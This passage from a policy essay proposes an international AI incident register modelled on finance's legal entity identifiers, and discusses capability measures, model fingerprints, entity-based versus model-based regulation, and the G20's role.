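The larger problem is that perplexity covers only pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good answers. The Rupture Brief reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss, about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal capability index. A later model, o3, scores 149 with roughly the same loss, according to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026).

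Kaplan therefore expects a limit on pretraining to push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which "may be a more dangerous path". Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, tried to measure how much progress would continue under such a limit, using models that anyone can download. Among models with equal perplexity, capability scores rose 52 percent as fast (range 35 to 75 percent) as the scores of the best downloadable models overall. If the best models gain 10 points a year, models held at one perplexity would gain about 5. On these figures, a limit could at most roughly halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to the leading companies' private models.

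The rival measure, Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index, combines many tests into a single score, but it also has comparability problems. Anthropic adapted the index and added mostly private tests of its own, so its scores do not match the research group's public ones, according to the online notes *Epoch AI*. Still, a broad index can show changes that perplexity misses. Mowshowitz observes that OpenAI's losses barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that within that period, in April 2024, growth in the best score on the public index sped up by 90 percent.

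Kaplan's objections are strong against a limit but weaker against a duty to report. Statisticians already publish series that readers can compare over time but not between countries, such as price indices based on different baskets of goods. If each developer reported its loss on an unchanged test, a regulator could see when that developer's progress sped up. Ajeya Cotra of METR, which evaluates AI models, was glad that OpenAI had published its figures and called perplexity a natural metric to track.

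To compare companies, an independent body would need a secret test text and would have to run the test itself on unreleased models. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic says it plans to admit outside evaluators to monitor three other measures: how much of its research AI performs, how well people oversee its agents, and how it divides its compute. For now, a shared incident record should probably name any tests and who ran them but leave out capability scores.

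### Six companies and any number of copies

The LEI exists because finance has millions of organisations to tell apart. Only a few companies build the most advanced AI, so officials could tell them apart without a 20-character code. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that six signed a voluntary accord with President Trump in September 2026 on internal controls, audits and board oversight.

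The small number is mostly an advantage, as it was for the bank hub. The LEI is more useful for the companies further down the chain, like Brightward and the hospitals, because there are many of them and they often have similar names.

Models fit the financial pattern less well. A company has one entry in its national register and cannot be in two places under two owners. A model is a file. Bremmer and Suleyman (2023), in *The AI power paradox*, stress how easily people can copy, share or steal one, and give the example of Meta's Llama-1, which leaked onto the internet within days of its release. (Ian Bremmer is a political scientist who founded the consultancy Eurasia Group, and Mustafa Suleyman then led the developer Inflection AI.)

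A developer can publish a fingerprint of a model, a short code calculated from its weights. An exact copy has the same fingerprint, so an investigator could prove that a file on a stranger's computer is LF-4. But changing a single weight produces a completely different fingerprint, and further training changes many weights, so an investigator could not use WardAssist's fingerprint to learn where it came from.

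Finance faced a similar problem before 2008, when banks bundled mortgages into securities and then bundled those securities into new ones, so investors had to trace the loans through several layers. There was always a contract to follow, because each layer had an issuer that owed money to the next. But someone who downloads an open-weight model, meaning one whose weights are public, may have no further contact with the developer and owe it nothing.

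If LF-4 were open-weight, Brightward could have built WardAssist without telling Larkfield. Larkfield would then have no report to file, and the record would name LF-4 only if Brightward chose to disclose it. A law could require Brightward to do so, because it is a registered company that wants to sell to hospitals. The system would fail when a person modifies LF-4 at home and uses it to commit fraud.

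The same limit applies to enforcement. Governments can copy the EU's "no LEI, no trade" rule when customers reach a model through its developer or a cloud company, and hospitals could refuse to buy software without a code identifying its model. But nobody can refuse service to a copy that already runs on its owner's computer. An AI register would therefore work like the LEI for commercial products but have little effect on anything else.

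### Rivalry between states

The case for copying financial institutions depends partly on the claim that financial regulators can cooperate despite political conflict. Eurasia Group's *Technoprudentialism* (2023) says they work "largely above normal politics and geopolitics" because everyone recognises how important stability is as a public good. GZERO Media's *Can the world learn how to govern artificial intelligence* points out that the United States, China and Europe cooperate in the FSB, the IMF and the BIS despite their conflicts.

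That is true of the institutions but less true of the data. China is a member of all three bodies, but its consolidated banking statistics are still incomplete. Confidentiality rules have delayed the FSB's work on hedge funds even among allies.

A report on an AI model's training compute or abilities could help a rival catch up, which is a reason for secrecy that seldom applies to bank statistics. If a Chinese bank fails, American banks may lose money, so both governments gain from seeing the danger early. Bremmer and Suleyman argued in 2023 that both governments see AI as a contest with one winner, in which the other side's lead is a greater risk than the technology itself. In September 2026, Bremmer still thought the two countries were heading for confrontation over AI, according to GZERO Media's *The world isn't governing AI fast enough* (2026).

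Incident reports are probably easier to share than reports on capability. China and the United States could warn each other about a fault in hospital software without revealing how to train a model. Companies may also be more open than governments expect. Pachocki acknowledged that publishing OpenAI's losses gave competitors a clearer view of its position, but published them anyway because the need for shared safety measures was more urgent. However, OpenAI chose which figures to release and when, so this does not show that it would accept a duty to report them.

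### Regulate the company or the model?

The shared record has codes for both companies and models, and proposals differ on which to regulate. Model-based regulation applies to any model that passes some threshold, while entity-based regulation applies to a company and everything it does with AI.

Pachocki's limits apply to models rather than companies, as does much of a plan from Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, for an American-led body that would vet frontier models before release. The argument for this approach is that a model's danger doesn't depend on who owns it. The approach also avoids restricting a large company's harmless products.

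Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argued for entity-based regulation in a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, partly on the ground that some risks come from how a company works and not from one model. The logs that Dean and Larsen propose and the internal controls in the White House accord also cover a whole company. If a company trains ten models with 2 × 10²⁵ operations each, it uses 2 × 10²⁶ in total, but none of the models reaches the 10²⁶ threshold in the state laws. The agent in the Medicare breach was internal, so a check before public release would not have covered it.

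Rules based on company size also have a gap, because a firm with ten employees could make an open-weight model more dangerous without being covered by them. California and New York combine model-based and size-based rules by covering only frontier models and adding duties for large developers.

Bank supervision is mainly entity-based. Supervisors look at the whole group because losses on one product can bring down the rest. An entity-based approach also seems the better starting point for reports on compute, oversight and security at the largest AI developers. Incident reports need to identify the model as well as the developer, since Larkfield's customers would have to know which version to switch off.

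### A stability board or a referee?

Bremmer and Suleyman proposed the best-known AI body modelled on the FSB. They argued that governments should treat AI like finance, looking for threats to the whole system's stability while letting useful activity continue. In the version published by Eurasia Group, a Geotechnology Stability Board would do this, and a separate scientific panel, like the one on climate change, would establish the facts. Bremmer and Suleyman also wanted AI companies to attend summits and sign agreements, arguing that governments neither understand nor control the technology.

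Companies are not members of the FSB. The FSB consults them, but national authorities make the decisions and apply them to firms under national law. Giving AI developers a formal role might produce better technical rules, but it would also let developers bargain over the rules that bind them.

In July, Constantin (2026) reported in *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI* that Hassabis prefers another financial model, FINRA, a private American body that writes and enforces rules for stockbrokers under government supervision. The proposed AI body would vet models and could slow the industry down if necessary. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, said that by late July the AI industry and the US government seemed close to agreeing on something of this kind, and that the details would decide whether it worked.

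FINRA can bar a broker from the market, which supplies the missing power to refuse a trade, but only in the United States. The FSB covers most of the world's financial system but cannot compel anyone. A shared incident record needs the FSB's reach more than FINRA's power, because national laws can require reporting and the international body only has to keep the codes and fields the same across countries.

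The G20, which launched both the DGI and the LEI, may soon take up AI incident reporting. Britain will hold the presidency in 2027 and wants members to agree on a "Manchester Compact" on AI, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). One of the compact's four principles is that developers would be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Britain's AI Security Institute was due to publish proposed international standards before the G20's meeting in Miami. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) supports British leadership but warns that the plan needs both the United States and China.

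### Three years or ten?

The LEI took about a decade to become common, but most of that time was spent getting companies to use it. American firms were using interim codes about a year after the G20 asked for a plan, and the bank hub had its first data within about two years of its consultation paper. But such systems can also take longer to introduce. Firms in the EU did not have to use the common transaction code for derivatives until more than nine years after experts began work on it.

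An AI record could match the speed of the faster examples because it can reuse the LEI and only a few developers would need to be persuaded. The LEI's founders, however, had just lived through a financial crisis. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) argues that rapid progress on global AI rules may be possible only after an AI crisis. The Medicare breach injured nobody and has not led to an international agreement.

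An interim version could start with the EU, California and New York, which will all have reporting laws in force from January 2027, and any other government that wants to join. It would include:

- an LEI for each frontier developer and its parent
- a code for each released model version, with a link to any model it came from
- an incident number that the first reporter generates and passes on
- counts of deaths, injuries and financial damage
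- the times of the harm, its discovery and the report
- a contact at each developer and each authority who can respond at any hour

Getting LEIs for six developers and their parent companies would take days and cost very little. Developers could begin assigning model codes with their next releases. The authorities would need longer, perhaps a year including a trial, to agree on when two reports describe the same incident.

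California's law does not provide for sending reports abroad, so the legal changes may take longer than the technical work. Developers could instead send the codes, times and counts to a shared index themselves, much as clients in some countries consented to the disclosure of their derivatives trades. Companies might agree to this in an accord before any legislature acted.

The largest developers could report compute next, once the authorities had chosen a unit and a way to audit the logs. Capability scores and agent counts should wait for an agreed method. Adapters like Brightward would join last and take the longest, because there are many of them and each would need a reason to register, such as a hospital that refuses to buy from an adapter without a code.

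The authorities could test the design with invented incidents. If officials in Dublin, Toronto and Washington cannot match three practice reports about WardAssist, they can change the fields before real reports accumulate.
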